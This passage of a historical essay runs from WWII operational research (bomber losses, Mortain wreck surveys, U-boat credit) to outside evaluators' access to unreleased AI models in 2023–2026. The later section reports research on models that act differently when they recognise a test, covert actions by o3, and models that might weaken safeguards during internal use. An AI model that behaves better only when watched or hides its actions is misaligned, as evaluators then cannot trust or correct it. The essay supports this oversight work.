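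Access to the files did not ensure that anyone would act on the section's findings. Bissonnette concludes that Harris, his deputy Robert Saundby and Dickins decided which reports left the section, and that they put heavier bombing ahead of saving crews. He counts about twice as much work on improving attacks as on reducing losses. Wakelam uses the section's correspondence to show a more receptive headquarters. When the scientists criticised the raids on Essen in July 1942, for example, Saundby wanted the whole command to have the report, and Harris told the groups to study it and brief their crews from it before the next attack.

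Well before 1944, Dickins's section worried that the attacks were too predictable, and it sent headquarters a memorandum recommending that the bombers be split into smaller forces or sent by widely separated routes. Dyson therefore exaggerated when he wrote that Dickins never raised serious questions about tactics. Headquarters saw the value of the idea but kept the old tactics until several bad nights early in 1944. It returned to the old tactics in March for raids on Berlin and Nuremberg, and lost 72 and 94 aircraft. The section had the records and drew a useful conclusion from them, but it could not make the command act sooner.

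### Crews who did not come back

Losses were harder to study than bombing because the most important witnesses were dead or in prison camps. The damage on returning aircraft can mislead analysts because it shows where a bomber could be hit and still fly home.

To estimate how often fire destroyed a bomber, the section also examined German aircraft that had crashed in Britain and found that about a quarter had come down in flames. It suggested that the proportion was similar for British bombers over Germany. Lists of prisoners showed that about 29 per cent of the missing men from Halifaxes had survived as prisoners, but only 11 per cent from Lancasters. The difference pointed to the Lancaster's poor escape hatch and cramped fuselage.

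These substitutes did not reveal in time the method many German fighters were using to attack. From mid-1943, some fighters carried guns that pointed steeply upwards, an arrangement the Germans called *Schräge Musik*. The pilot flew underneath a bomber, where its gunners could not see him, and fired up into it.

Dyson said in a 1998 interview, *Failure to provide defence for pilots*, that the section discovered these guns only after the war. In his 2006 memoir, he says only that the section learned of them too late to do anything. He blamed the section rather than the command.

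The later version is probably closer to the truth. If the extracts in circulation from *Enemy Tactics Against Bombers*, a monthly report that the section seems to have produced, are accurate, the command knew a good deal before the war ended. The January 1944 report drew attention to four attacks from almost vertically below. By July 1944 the command had a description of cannon mounted at 70 degrees, and a tentative estimate that 10 or 20 per cent of fighters carried them. Dyson, who worked in the statistical group, may simply not have heard what his colleagues knew. There is no sign that intelligence officers had the information earlier and kept it from the section.

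The delay is understandable. Suppose there are 100 attacks from behind, in which half the bombers get home, and 100 from below, in which only 5 do. The returning crews report 50 attacks from behind and 5 from below, so an analyst who counts reports will think that one attack in eleven comes from below, when the true proportion is half. Of the 145 bombers lost, 95 were attacked from below. Four reports in a month could therefore have meant many losses, but an analyst could not tell how many without some idea of the crews' chances of surviving to report.

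Dyson thought he had missed two clues. Evaders told him that they had seen no fighter before the shells hit, and his own study suggested that experienced crews did no better than beginners. Both clues fit an attack from below, but they also fit an ordinary attack from behind on a dark night or a direct hit from an anti-aircraft gun. They did not by themselves point to upward-firing guns, but they could have justified studying the combat reports more closely and adding a question for crews about the direction of fire.

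*Bomber Command Strategy* (2017) describes a monthly report on losses and interceptions, but the list in *Operational Research in R.A.F. Bomber Command* (Kelly's History) notes that the section wrote none in the first half of 1943 and covered those months in a summary in July. The gap ended at about the time the new guns came into use, so it probably did not hide them, but the section had no recent run of monthly reports to make a change easy to see.

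### The fighters' movements

In another case the scientists had access to the evidence. After each raid the section mapped the bombers' routes, the interceptions and the observed losses. It also read intercepted German radio traffic, which showed where the night fighters had gathered and when they had moved. Access to this traffic was separate from access to Ultra. But the section did not plot the fighters' movements on the same map as the bombers' routes until early 1944.

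When the section finally drew the maps this way, it could see how the fighters were getting into the bomber stream. According to the Air Ministry history, it would probably have understood the rising losses sooner if it had drawn them this way from the beginning. The delay came from how the section arranged the information, since it had always had access to the radio traffic and used it in its nightly reports.

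Headquarters could also be too confident in its information. Late in 1944 its research teams decided that the German defences had fallen into "hopeless confusion and impotence". Canada's official air force history notes that heavy losses on a raid against Bochum did not fit this assessment at all. Low losses on earlier raids could have meant either that the defences had collapsed or that the fighters had gone to the wrong place. Analysts could not tell which from the number of bombers lost, but they might have been able to from intercepted orders and the fighters' tracks.

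### Homing on Monica

Monica had a more serious fault than false alarms. It sent out radio pulses, and German fighters eventually carried a receiver that let them follow the pulses to the bomber. Aircrew Remembered repeats a claim by the aviation writer Bill Gunston that by the middle of 1944 Monica had caused more bomber losses than any other device. The claim is difficult to verify, and Dyson's result does not obviously support it, since he found almost no difference in losses between aircraft with and without Monica.

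Still, his result does not rule out serious harm. The Germans may not yet have been using the receiver on many of the nights he studied, and they could not follow sets that crews had switched off. A fighter that followed Monica into the stream could also attack any bomber it found there. If homing caused 6 extra losses, spread at random across a raid by 100 aircraft with Monica and 200 without, about 2 would be fitted aircraft and 4 unfitted. The loss rate would rise by two percentage points in both groups, so comparing them would not reveal the extra losses.

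To detect this, the section would have had to compare whole raids on which every set was off with similar raids on which crews used them. The command could have ordered such a trial if it had suspected a problem. The section knew of this kind of risk, because it had discussed the possibility that the Germans would use the signals from airborne radio jammers to find the aircraft. But nothing in the Air Ministry history suggests that intelligence officers knew about the homing receiver early on and failed to tell the scientists. The scientists could not have identified the receiver from the loss records, and Dyson had designed his study to find out whether Monica protected the bombers that carried it, not whether it endangered the rest.

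## What captured ground, enemy records and declassification later showed, 1943 onwards

Bomber Command's scientists had to study raids on German cities from photographs and crews' reports. In Normandy, from June 1944, the army's scientists could walk over a battlefield within days of the fighting and compare pilots' claims with what they found on the ground.

The army had been slow to allow this. *Operation Research and 21 Army Group* (Copp, 1994) describes a proposal to study anti-tank guns in the Middle East that failed because nobody from headquarters except the commander-in-chief could visit the battle area. Late in 1943 Charles Ellis, the army's scientific adviser, asked General Montgomery whether he would like scientists to observe his battles. Montgomery, who commanded 21 Army Group (the British and Canadian armies preparing to invade France), is said to have replied, "I observe my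 own battles." He would not give operational information to the army's research group in England, but he accepted a scientific adviser, the physicist Basil Schonland, and an operational research section attached to his headquarters.

No. 2 Operational Research Section was a dozen or so scientists in uniform. In the early weeks of the campaign in northwest Europe, they could drive to the front in half an hour. They also had the RAF's daily log of attacks and the army's intelligence summaries and casualty returns, and they could question prisoners. According to the section's own history, *Operational Research in Northwest Europe* (1946), they had almost complete freedom to choose where they went and which units they visited.

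### Pilots' claims at Mortain

On 7 August 1944 German armoured divisions attacked through Mortain towards the coast, to cut off the American forces that had broken out of Normandy. The mist cleared around midday. RAF Typhoons armed with rockets flew 294 sorties against the Germans before dark, and American aircraft flew about 200. The section later compared the pilots' claims with the vehicles it found:

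| | Claimed destroyed | Claimed probably destroyed | Claimed damaged | Found on the ground, all causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks and other armoured vehicles | 153 | 43 | 56 | 78 |
| Other vehicles | 148 | 20 | 60 | 50 |
| Total | 301 | 63 | 116 | 128 |

Honest pilots could easily overstate how many tanks they had destroyed. The blog *Typhoons in the Battle of Mortain, August 1944* (2019) reproduces the RAF's official narrative, which gives several reasons. A pilot had to pull out of his dive as soon as he fired, so his camera could not record where the rockets landed. Several pilots might attack the same tank and each claim it. Pilots were also likely to call any armoured vehicle they saw from the air a tank.

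The scientists searched the area between 12 and 20 August. To decide what had destroyed a vehicle, they examined the damage and the ground around it. An aircraft rocket usually left an oval crater about 8 feet by 5 and 18 inches deep. The spent motor, which looked like a three-foot length of drainpipe, was usually nearby. A shell made a shallower, pear-shaped crater and threw the earth out in the shape of a butterfly's wings. German crews who blew up their own tanks set off the charge in a standard place, and its metal canister was often still there.

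The cause was easy to identify in some cases. One wrecked troop carrier had rocket craters all round it, and an armour-piercing shell had set off the ammunition in a Panther tank. Another Panther had holes in the turret that a shell might have made, but there were bomb craters within 15 yards, so the investigators thought a direct hit by a bomb more likely. A third Panther was undamaged, and the crew had even left the gunsight. The investigators could tell that the crew had abandoned it, but not whether they had been afraid of rockets or of American infantry.

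They credited air weapons with 33 of the 128 vehicles, about one for every nine that the pilots had claimed as destroyed. Even if aircraft had also destroyed every vehicle whose cause of loss was unknown, the total would have been only about a quarter of the claim. (The blog gives 128 as the number of unarmoured vehicles, but it seems to be the total.)

### What the search could miss

The Typhoons attacked on one afternoon, and the armies then fought over the same ground for four more days. If a rocket disabled a tank on the 7th and artillery hit it on the 10th, the investigators could easily have credited the artillery. Army engineers were also clearing away the wrecks. On 13 August, scientists from the RAF's own section, who made a parallel survey, examined 25 vehicles on one road between 7.30 am and 3 pm, and by the time they finished, the engineers had cleared the road.

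The blog argues that the army's scientists also searched too small an area, mostly just north of Mortain, when many of the aircraft may have been attacking German columns further back. It suggests that the Germans towed some wrecks away and mentions three salvage depots that the RAF's scientists reached only after nearly all the vehicles had gone.

The section had considered whether the Germans had removed some of the wrecks. It had questioned prisoners, and believed that the German repair teams were already leaving Normandy. It also pointed out that the Germans would have had plenty to do recovering the vehicles that pilots claimed only as damaged or probably destroyed, 99 of them armoured. Even if American troops had destroyed none of the armoured vehicles, the claim of 153 destroyed could be right only if at least 75 wrecks had been removed or overlooked. American artillery and infantry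 had destroyed most of the wrecked tanks.

The report had weaker evidence that it had not missed many wrecks. It relied partly on an investigator who had flown low over the area and seen nothing new. But in their postwar history, the scientists admitted that searching from the air had been "not however a great success".

The blog also questions the army scientists' objectivity, because the army and the RAF were arguing about what aircraft could do. But the RAF's scientists reached very similar conclusions, though they expressed them more cautiously, so bias is unlikely to explain the low count. Their agreement doesn't show whether wrecks were missed, because both teams looked in the same places. The search probably did miss some of what the aircraft destroyed, but not nearly enough to make the claims accurate. When the two sections worked together in the Ardennes that winter, they found only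 one tank definitely destroyed by American fighter-bombers for every hundred claimed, although deep snow hid many of the wrecks.

Counting wrecks also could not measure how much the aircraft had delayed the Germans. On the evening of 7 August, the German Seventh Army's chief of staff reported that fighter-bombers had held the attack at a standstill since one o'clock. He had a motive to blame them, since his own air force had failed to appear, but prisoners also said they were terrified of the rockets. The section concluded that the air attacks had a considerable effect. The survey suggested using Typhoons to halt a column and frighten its crews while ground troops did most of the destroying, rather than sending them to destroy tanks, as a commander who believed the claims would have done.

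On 14 August, while the scientists were still searching, the press report *Havoc Among Tanks* gave the public a more dramatic account. It described whole columns of tanks "all utterly destroyed and burnt out", but also mentioned that German crews had blown up some of their own tanks.

### Burnt lorries on the road to the Seine

After Mortain the Germans retreated through Falaise and across the Seine, leaving so many vehicles behind that the section could not examine each one and looked for a short cut. In a sample of 153 lorries and cars, 77 of the 84 that aircraft had hit were burnt, compared with only 4 of the 69 that aircraft had not hit. On the most crowded roads, where it counted about 3,000 vehicles, the section therefore assumed that aircraft had hit any burnt lorry.

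Nearer the Seine the rule stopped working, because the Germans were setting fire to lorries they could not get across the river. Anyone working only from a table of burnt and unburnt vehicles would have credited the air forces with fires the Germans had set. The section avoided this mistake because it could ask local people and look for aircraft cannon marks on the road.

Local people were less reliable about numbers. One man insisted that about 20,000 vehicles had crossed the Seine on a chain ferry near his home. The ferry carried four lorries at a time, about four times an hour, for five nights and three days. The section worked out that it could have carried about 1,500.

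### Captured railway records

In 1943 Solly Zuckerman, an anatomist who had studied the effects of explosions on people early in the war, led a survey unit in Sicily, where he could compare the bombing with the railways' captured records of engines, wagons and traffic. He concluded that bombing the main rail centres, where the railways kept and repaired their engines, did more harm than cutting individual lines or bridges. This became a central argument for the Transportation Plan, the bombing of the French and Belgian railways before the Normandy landings. In September 1944 he set up a Bombing Analysis Unit in France to study the results.

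Photographs could show a wrecked rail yard but not how many trains ran afterwards. If a raid cut traffic from 100 trains a day to 40, a photograph from the first morning would look the same whether or not traffic recovered to 90 within three days. The railways had recorded their traffic before and after each raid for their own purposes, but analysts still had to allow for coal shortages or a retreating army, which could also reduce traffic.

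### The German list of U-boat losses

At sea there was no captured ground to inspect, so analysts had to wait for the German navy's records to check how many U-boats the Allies had sunk. The Allies' total for the whole war was only about 6 per cent too low, although their total for the nine months to March 1941 had been more than 50 per cent too high.

An error of 6 per cent is small compared with the rise in U-boat losses in 1943. The Naval Submarine League's *World War II Operations Research* puts German losses at 193 U-boats in the 44 months to April 1943 and 100 in the next three months, a rise from about 4 a month to 33.

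But assessments can add up to a nearly correct total and still be too inaccurate for comparing weapons. Suppose that two weapons each sink 10 U-boats in 100 attacks. The first leaves a lot of oil on the surface, so the assessors credit it with 13 sinkings, but they credit the second with only 8. Their total of 21 is close to the true 20, yet the first weapon looks about 60 per cent better than the second. Finding such an error requires matching individual attacks with individual losses. German records often did not show the cause of a loss, because when a U-boat was lost with its whole crew, nobody was left to report what had sunk it.

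### What the analysts could publish

The scientists wrote most of their histories soon after the war, mainly for each other. The army section wrote its history for internal use, but in 1946 the Scientific Adviser to the Army Council circulated it more widely, unedited, and stressed that it was not an official document. Earlier, during the Normandy campaign, the section's guide to heavy bombing was vetoed as "too contentious and outspoken" and never went beyond Montgomery's headquarters. An edited collection of the section's reports, *Montgomery's Scientists*, appeared in 2000.

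Waddington wrote his history of Coastal Command's section as an official report, in 1946 according to the Centre for Maritime Historical Studies, and the public could not read it until 1973. In the United States, *Antisubmarine Warfare in World War II* (Sternhell and Thorndike, 1946) covered similar ground and circulated widely in the Navy Department in April 1946. Naval staffs could therefore study the subject long before historians could.

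The Air Ministry history of 1963 was on public sale, so it could disclose less. It reprinted the army section's notes on telling a rocket crater from a shell crater, which no longer needed to be secret. It named some of the sources for the Admiralty's estimates of U-boats in the Bay of Biscay, but could refer to the rest only as "other information".

An attentive reader could tell from those two words that something was missing, but not how much it mattered. A naval planner in 1965 could have concluded that radio bearings and knowledge of U-boats' habits were nearly enough to estimate the number of U-boats to within 20 per cent. If he had planned a defence against Soviet submarines on that basis, he would have expected far too much of his direction-finding stations.

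The Ultra secret became widely known in 1974, when F. W. Winterbotham, who had organised the distribution of decrypts to commanders, published *The Ultra Secret*. He wrote largely from memory. Historians could begin checking such accounts in 1977, when the government started to release the decrypts.

### Dividing the credit

The disclosure of Ultra barely affected some of the analysts' findings. Williams's count of how long U-boats had been out of sight came from aircrews' reports, and the argument for painting aircraft white did not rely on decrypts. Studies that compared different periods or used the Admiralty's estimates of U-boat numbers needed re-examining, because Ultra had affected both the operations and the estimates.

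Historians have since disagreed about how to divide the credit. Copp credits work by Blackett's scientists on convoys and aircraft camouflage with reshaping Allied strategy. Some books published after 1974 gave Ultra so much credit that Gardner and others later argued it deserved less. The Naval Submarine League divides the credit among many people and efforts but does not say how much each contributed.

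There may be no single way to divide the credit for sinking U-boats between decrypts and better tactics, because their effects multiplied each other. Suppose that aircraft would have sunk 5 U-boats in some period without either. Decrypts double the number of attacks and better tactics triple the chance that each attack succeeds, so the aircraft sink 30. Without the decrypts they would have sunk 15, which is 15 fewer, and without the better tactics 10, which is 20 fewer. Those two losses add up to 35, more than the aircraft sank. Two historians could both be right about these figures and still disagree about what percentage of the sinkings to credit to the decrypts.

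The real figures are much less certain. The main source for the Air Ministry history was a set of accounts that the sections wrote about themselves after the war, when they had an incentive to remember their successes. Only a few sections had kept operations record books. The preface warns that many results came from scientists and staff officers working together, but the sections' accounts are a poor guide to who first had an idea. Schonland (2006) complained in *Working with Montgomery*, a memoir he wrote in 1951, that he had to work without the war diaries of his own office and of the army section.

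Many reports survive. The National Archives' *Ministry of Supply and War Office* catalogue entry lists 2,703 files and volumes of army operational research and related work, which the Ministry of Defence began to hand over in 1984. Wakelam (2020), in *Harris's Scientists*, describes the Bomber Command section's own post-war report, which is now online. But a finished report usually gives the result without recording what the author had been shown, or by whom. If a report on U-boats doesn't mention decrypts, a censor may have removed the passage, and a surviving draft could show this. To find out how much the Bay of Biscay studies relied on Ultra, a historian would need the Tracking Room's working papers for particular months, showing which U-boats it had counted from decrypts and which from bearings or sightings.

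## Safety researchers' access to unreleased AI models, 2023 to 2026

Bomber Command's analysts had to reconstruct each raid from what the surviving crews brought back. Someone studying an AI model can run it thousands of times under chosen conditions, even before its public release, if the developer permits this. An unreleased model is one that its developer is training, testing or using internally but has not offered to the public. External evaluators are people or organizations outside the developer that test its models or examine its safety evidence. How much they can find out depends on how much access to the model the developer gives them.

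### What a developer can open

The most basic form of access, which researchers call black-box access, lets an evaluator send the model prompts and read its answers. Without this access, nobody outside the company can tell before release whether a new model will give usable instructions for an attack. Evaluators also need to run many tasks to find rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in one task in a thousand, an evaluator who runs 500 tasks has a 61 per cent chance of never seeing it, but with 5,000 tasks the chance falls below 1 per cent.

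Some interfaces also return log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each possible next word. An evaluator can then learn from a single response that a word had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being chosen. Estimating that chance by sampling would take tens of thousands of responses.

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and they add filters to catch what gets through. A refusal therefore doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. To measure how much harm a model could do if someone bypassed its safeguards, an evaluator needs a version without them. Researchers call a model that does not refuse "helpful-only".

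Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. If a model fails a hacking test, its reasoning may contain a serious attempt that got stuck or a plan to fail on purpose. The score is the same either way, so an evaluator needs the raw reasoning to tell whether the failure was deliberate.

Reading a model's reasoning is sometimes not enough. Recent models often write that they seem to be in a test, and they may behave better as a result. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. Removing passages about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. The two starting rates presumably differ because only the first set of runs already mentioned a test. On the first pair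 of figures, a test that the model recognises would miss nearly half of its misbehaviour. The researchers could discover this only because they could edit the reasoning.

A model can also distinguish tests from real use without writing anything about it. To detect this, an evaluator needs the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it produces an answer. According to Apollo Research, Anthropic found signs of unwritten test recognition in Claude Mythos Preview at a rate of 6.5 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent for written recognition. If the two groups do not overlap, someone who read only the model's written reasoning would have found about one case in nine. The 6.5 per cent is an estimate, because the methods for interpreting activations can be wrong. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal patterns connected with tests, some kinds of misbehaviour became more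 common.

Fine-tuning is further training on new examples. Evaluators need to fine-tune a model to learn whether a little extra training would bring out a dangerous skill that prompts alone do not reveal. Anyone who stole the model could do the same training.

Information about a model's training helps evaluators judge how far to trust a good result. If a model passes a deception test 99 per cent of the time after being trained on similar tests, the score is weak evidence about how it will behave elsewhere. Evaluators also need to know what the training rewarded, since it may have encouraged the model to hide its mistakes.

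Finally, a test shortly before release cannot show what the model did while the developer's own staff were using it. A model that writes code on company systems could weaken the company's safeguards before it is released. An evaluator needs access to the version in internal use to find out whether a model has tried to do this.

### Testing before release

Early proposals for outside access sought a compromise between publishing a model and withholding it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) cites Shevlane's 2022 work and a 2023 paper by Bucknall and Trager on "structured access", in which researchers use a controlled interface that can give them more access than the public has.

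In practice, access was less orderly. Since launching GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI has supported outside tests of early checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. One tester was the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team later became the nonprofit METR. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* repeats a warning that ARC would have to test the final version, and do its own fine-tuning, before anyone could reliably judge the risks of the launched model. It also describes METR's early work with developers as informal pilots.

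Early access took time to become routine. According to the *GPT-4o system card*, METR and Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting deception by AI models, worked on that model after its text version was public. For o3 in 2025, outside assessors received both early checkpoints and final launch candidates, according to OpenAI's answers in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). That met one of ARC's two conditions, but TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR was concerned about how little time it had. Later that year, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. In a few days, evaluators can run tests they have already prepared, but they have little time to design a new one when a result looks strange.

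Developers were also cautious about giving each other access. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had tested each other's models with some of the external safeguards relaxed. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* notes that the models were public.

Meanwhile METR had begun reviewing the evidence in Anthropic's risk reports. For a 2025 pilot, METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. For a report on Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026, METR read the unredacted text and assessed the scope of Anthropic's redactions and the reasons for them (METR 2026). These reviews gave METR much more context than a week of prompting could, but Anthropic had chosen the argument and most of the evidence.

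Anthropic's February 2026 report included a section on the risk that AI would automate AI research. That section relied substantially on internal tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey, none of which Anthropic published in full. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers say they had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company. They did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

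METR also wrote its own assessment of several companies, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which is unusually open about METR's bargaining with them. The companies had some interesting supporting details removed, and the text doesn't note every removal. METR had offered participants a "silent exit option", presumably a way to withdraw without a public announcement. It also set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions because its work depends on good relations with the companies. The absence of a complaint therefore doesn't prove that METR was content with every redaction.

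By July 2026, outside testing of unreleased versions was common enough to allow comparisons over time. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists an assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage, in which Apollo compared the model with pre-release checkpoints and other recent OpenAI models. If a problem appears only in the later checkpoints, the evaluator knows which part of training to ask about.

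From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI to test its system for monitoring AI agents. They could consult internal code, documentation and some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied them on site and that their OpenAI-issued devices never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. The evaluators had no right to disclose independently what OpenAI had redacted, and they had not verified that OpenAI's fixes worked.

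### Proposed terms for access

Several groups have tried to replace this case-by-case bargaining with common terms. Charnock and colleagues separate three things a developer can restrict: access to the model, information about it, and time. They found that access before release ranged from none to more than 20 working days. They propose three access levels.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
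|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: prompts and answers, sometimes with reasoning | Minimal | Minor updates or models with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: also some internals, such as log-probabilities | Substantial | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: activations, gradients and fine-tuning | Comprehensive | Step-changes in capability, or releases that depend on the results |

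(Gradients show how small changes inside the model would alter its output.)

The levels are an attempt to interpret the European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign the Code must give external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. This can mean current "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes, but the Code does not specify concretely what any of these requires. Matching them to AL1, AL2 and AL3, in that order, is Charnock and colleagues' own interpretation.

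If the access level depends on the model's expected risk, a developer who believes that a new model is a minor update will offer AL1, which gives the evaluator the least chance of discovering that the developer is wrong. An evaluator could reasonably ask to start at AL2 and move down only if the early results are reassuring.

Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators need deeper access because models may recognize when they are being tested. The system cards (safety documents that developers publish with their models) for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark, among others, report that the models wrote about possibly being in a test. Apollo argues that evaluators should therefore assume that this distorts any black-box result. It wants them to have access, at minimum, to raw reasoning, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, relevant tools and activations. It also argues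 that outside evaluators should be able to suppress test recognition inside a model if the developer can.

It also proposes parity, meaning that outsiders should get access functionally equivalent to what the developer's own evaluators used, unless the developer can show that outsiders don't need it. This would help where the Code is vague. According to Apollo Research, the Code's "adequate access" for in-house evaluators includes reasoning, activations, gradients and log-probability data where appropriate, so the Code is more specific about employees' access than about outsiders'.

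Apollo Research has an obvious interest in getting more access, and its best figures on activations came from Anthropic's own staff. Those figures show that looking inside a model can reveal a problem, but a company can do that without outsiders. The case for outside access depends on whether the public should have to trust the company to look and to publish what it finds. Giving outsiders the same access as the developer's own testers is a sensible minimum, though it would not help if the developer never ran the relevant test.

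The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence research institute, studied the security risks of third-party access. With support from Google, its task force held three workshops and consulted 39 experts for *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). The paper gives an indicative severity rating for each of seven risks under each of six types of access, from sending prompts to using the developer's computing infrastructure. The risks are model theft, capability reconstruction, model manipulation, safety bypass, accidental exposure, credential compromise and access persistence.

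A matrix like this can make an argument about "security" more precise. An evaluator who can only send prompts can't copy the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), but he could lose a password, or his account might still work after the contract ends. Better account management would address both risks, and neither is a reason to withhold the model's reasoning. But the matrix covers only the dangers of access. To decide whether access is worth the risk, a developer would also need to know which dangerous behaviour the evaluator would miss without access.

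### The September 2026 commitments

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with continuing access to its systems and staff. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged on 12 September to do the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) describes access "comparable to an employee's", which would let evaluators watch models during training and speak directly to staff. Later that month both companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which included a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

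They then had to agree on what evaluators could publish. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story carried by NDTV, reports that both companies had sought significant control over publication because they feared for their trade secrets. METR responded by proposing private staff interviews, timely publication and openness about limits and redactions.

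Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had started giving METR employee-like access. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research set out its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce set out its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds details of Apollo's access.

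| Arrangement | People and time | Access | Publication | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, from October | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No veto on findings about risks, incidents and practices; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly | NDTV |
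| SecureBio at Anthropic | Under way in October | Review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval | NDTV |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Relevant code and data, training results, checkpoints and approved staff, within agreed claims, models and periods | Independent conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the evidence published | UA.News |
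| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, including at least one internal-only model; raw reasoning, selected internal tests and many past transcripts | Editorial control, subject to redactions; nothing about internal-only models | Transluce |

METR's work at OpenAI begins with the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour. METR can sample checkpoints and consult training and monitoring records for that run. Goodfire is to study the internals of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will also publish some findings.

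METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest to the September promises. Anthropic's other partnerships are more limited. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is on the first of three planned tiers, where evaluators need approval to publish. At the second tier, they can publish without approval, subject to redactions. The third tier, which METR is on, adds employee-like access.

Accenture, which is to work through its AI business Faculty, already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, which raises a separate question about Accenture's independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports an open letter in which evaluators argued against such ties. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work, whereas OpenAI doesn't pay Transluce and covers only its computing, equipment and workspace.

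OpenAI's arrangements fall well short of Altman's pledge. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but comes to the same conclusion. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. The magazine also objects that OpenAI has set different terms for each assessor and has the final say on much of what they can investigate.

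The restriction on Transluce matters most for unreleased models. If its staff found the same deceptive behaviour in a released model and an internal-only model, but much more often in the internal-only one, they could publish only the lower rate. Readers would then think the problem was smaller than Transluce knew it to be. Larnder's 1943 memorandum had a similar effect by keeping a command's failures out of reports for other headquarters. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could act on them, but outside researchers could not check whether it had.

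Even so, the November agreements have better terms than the July exercise. In July, the evaluators could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions. Under the new agreements, Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Apollo Research can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI has agreed not to hide information merely because it is unfavourable.

Results from embedded work were still scarce at the end of November. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November, but METR describes both on its website as external reviews. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI had not begun.

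### Employees and outsiders

"Employee-level access" is hard to define because employees do not all see the same things. Anthropic compares METR's access with that of its risk assessment teams, which implies that other teams have different access. This compartmentalization resembles that of the wartime services. METR accounts for it in its proposal, as quoted by Mother Jones, by asking for the code and infrastructure access of "an employee studying similar questions".

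However, an evaluator with the same access as a safety team won't learn about a change if the people who train models don't tell that team. For example, a new design might have the model do more of its reasoning internally and write less of it down, and safety researchers would need to know this before they relied on the written reasoning. METR can't see the model architecture at Anthropic, so it might have to ask staff whether such a change had happened.

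An employee can also come across things that nobody thought to show them. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, criticises OpenAI's programme on this point in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story reposted by HeadTopics. She points out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages, and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any unapproved employee who approaches them. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

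The approval rule is likely to be a bigger obstacle than it appears. An employee worried about a training run has to let the company know that he wants to discuss it, and that might stop him. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI against mistaken gossip, and Apollo can report that the company declined to confirm something. But it makes access to the underlying records more important, since conversation alone may not yield a publishable finding.

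Outside evaluators also have advantages. An embedded evaluator with METR's terms can publish findings that the developer dislikes. Its staff do not depend on the developer for promotion, although their organisation may depend on it for future access. An evaluator who works with several developers can also notice when one omits a test that the others consider routine.

### Reasons for limits, and some answers

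Anthropic says it does not publish everything about its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Charnock and colleagues write that giving evaluators access carries similar risks. A malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Someone who learned how to defeat the safety filters could leak the method. People who work for several companies might accidentally pass one company's technical knowledge to another.

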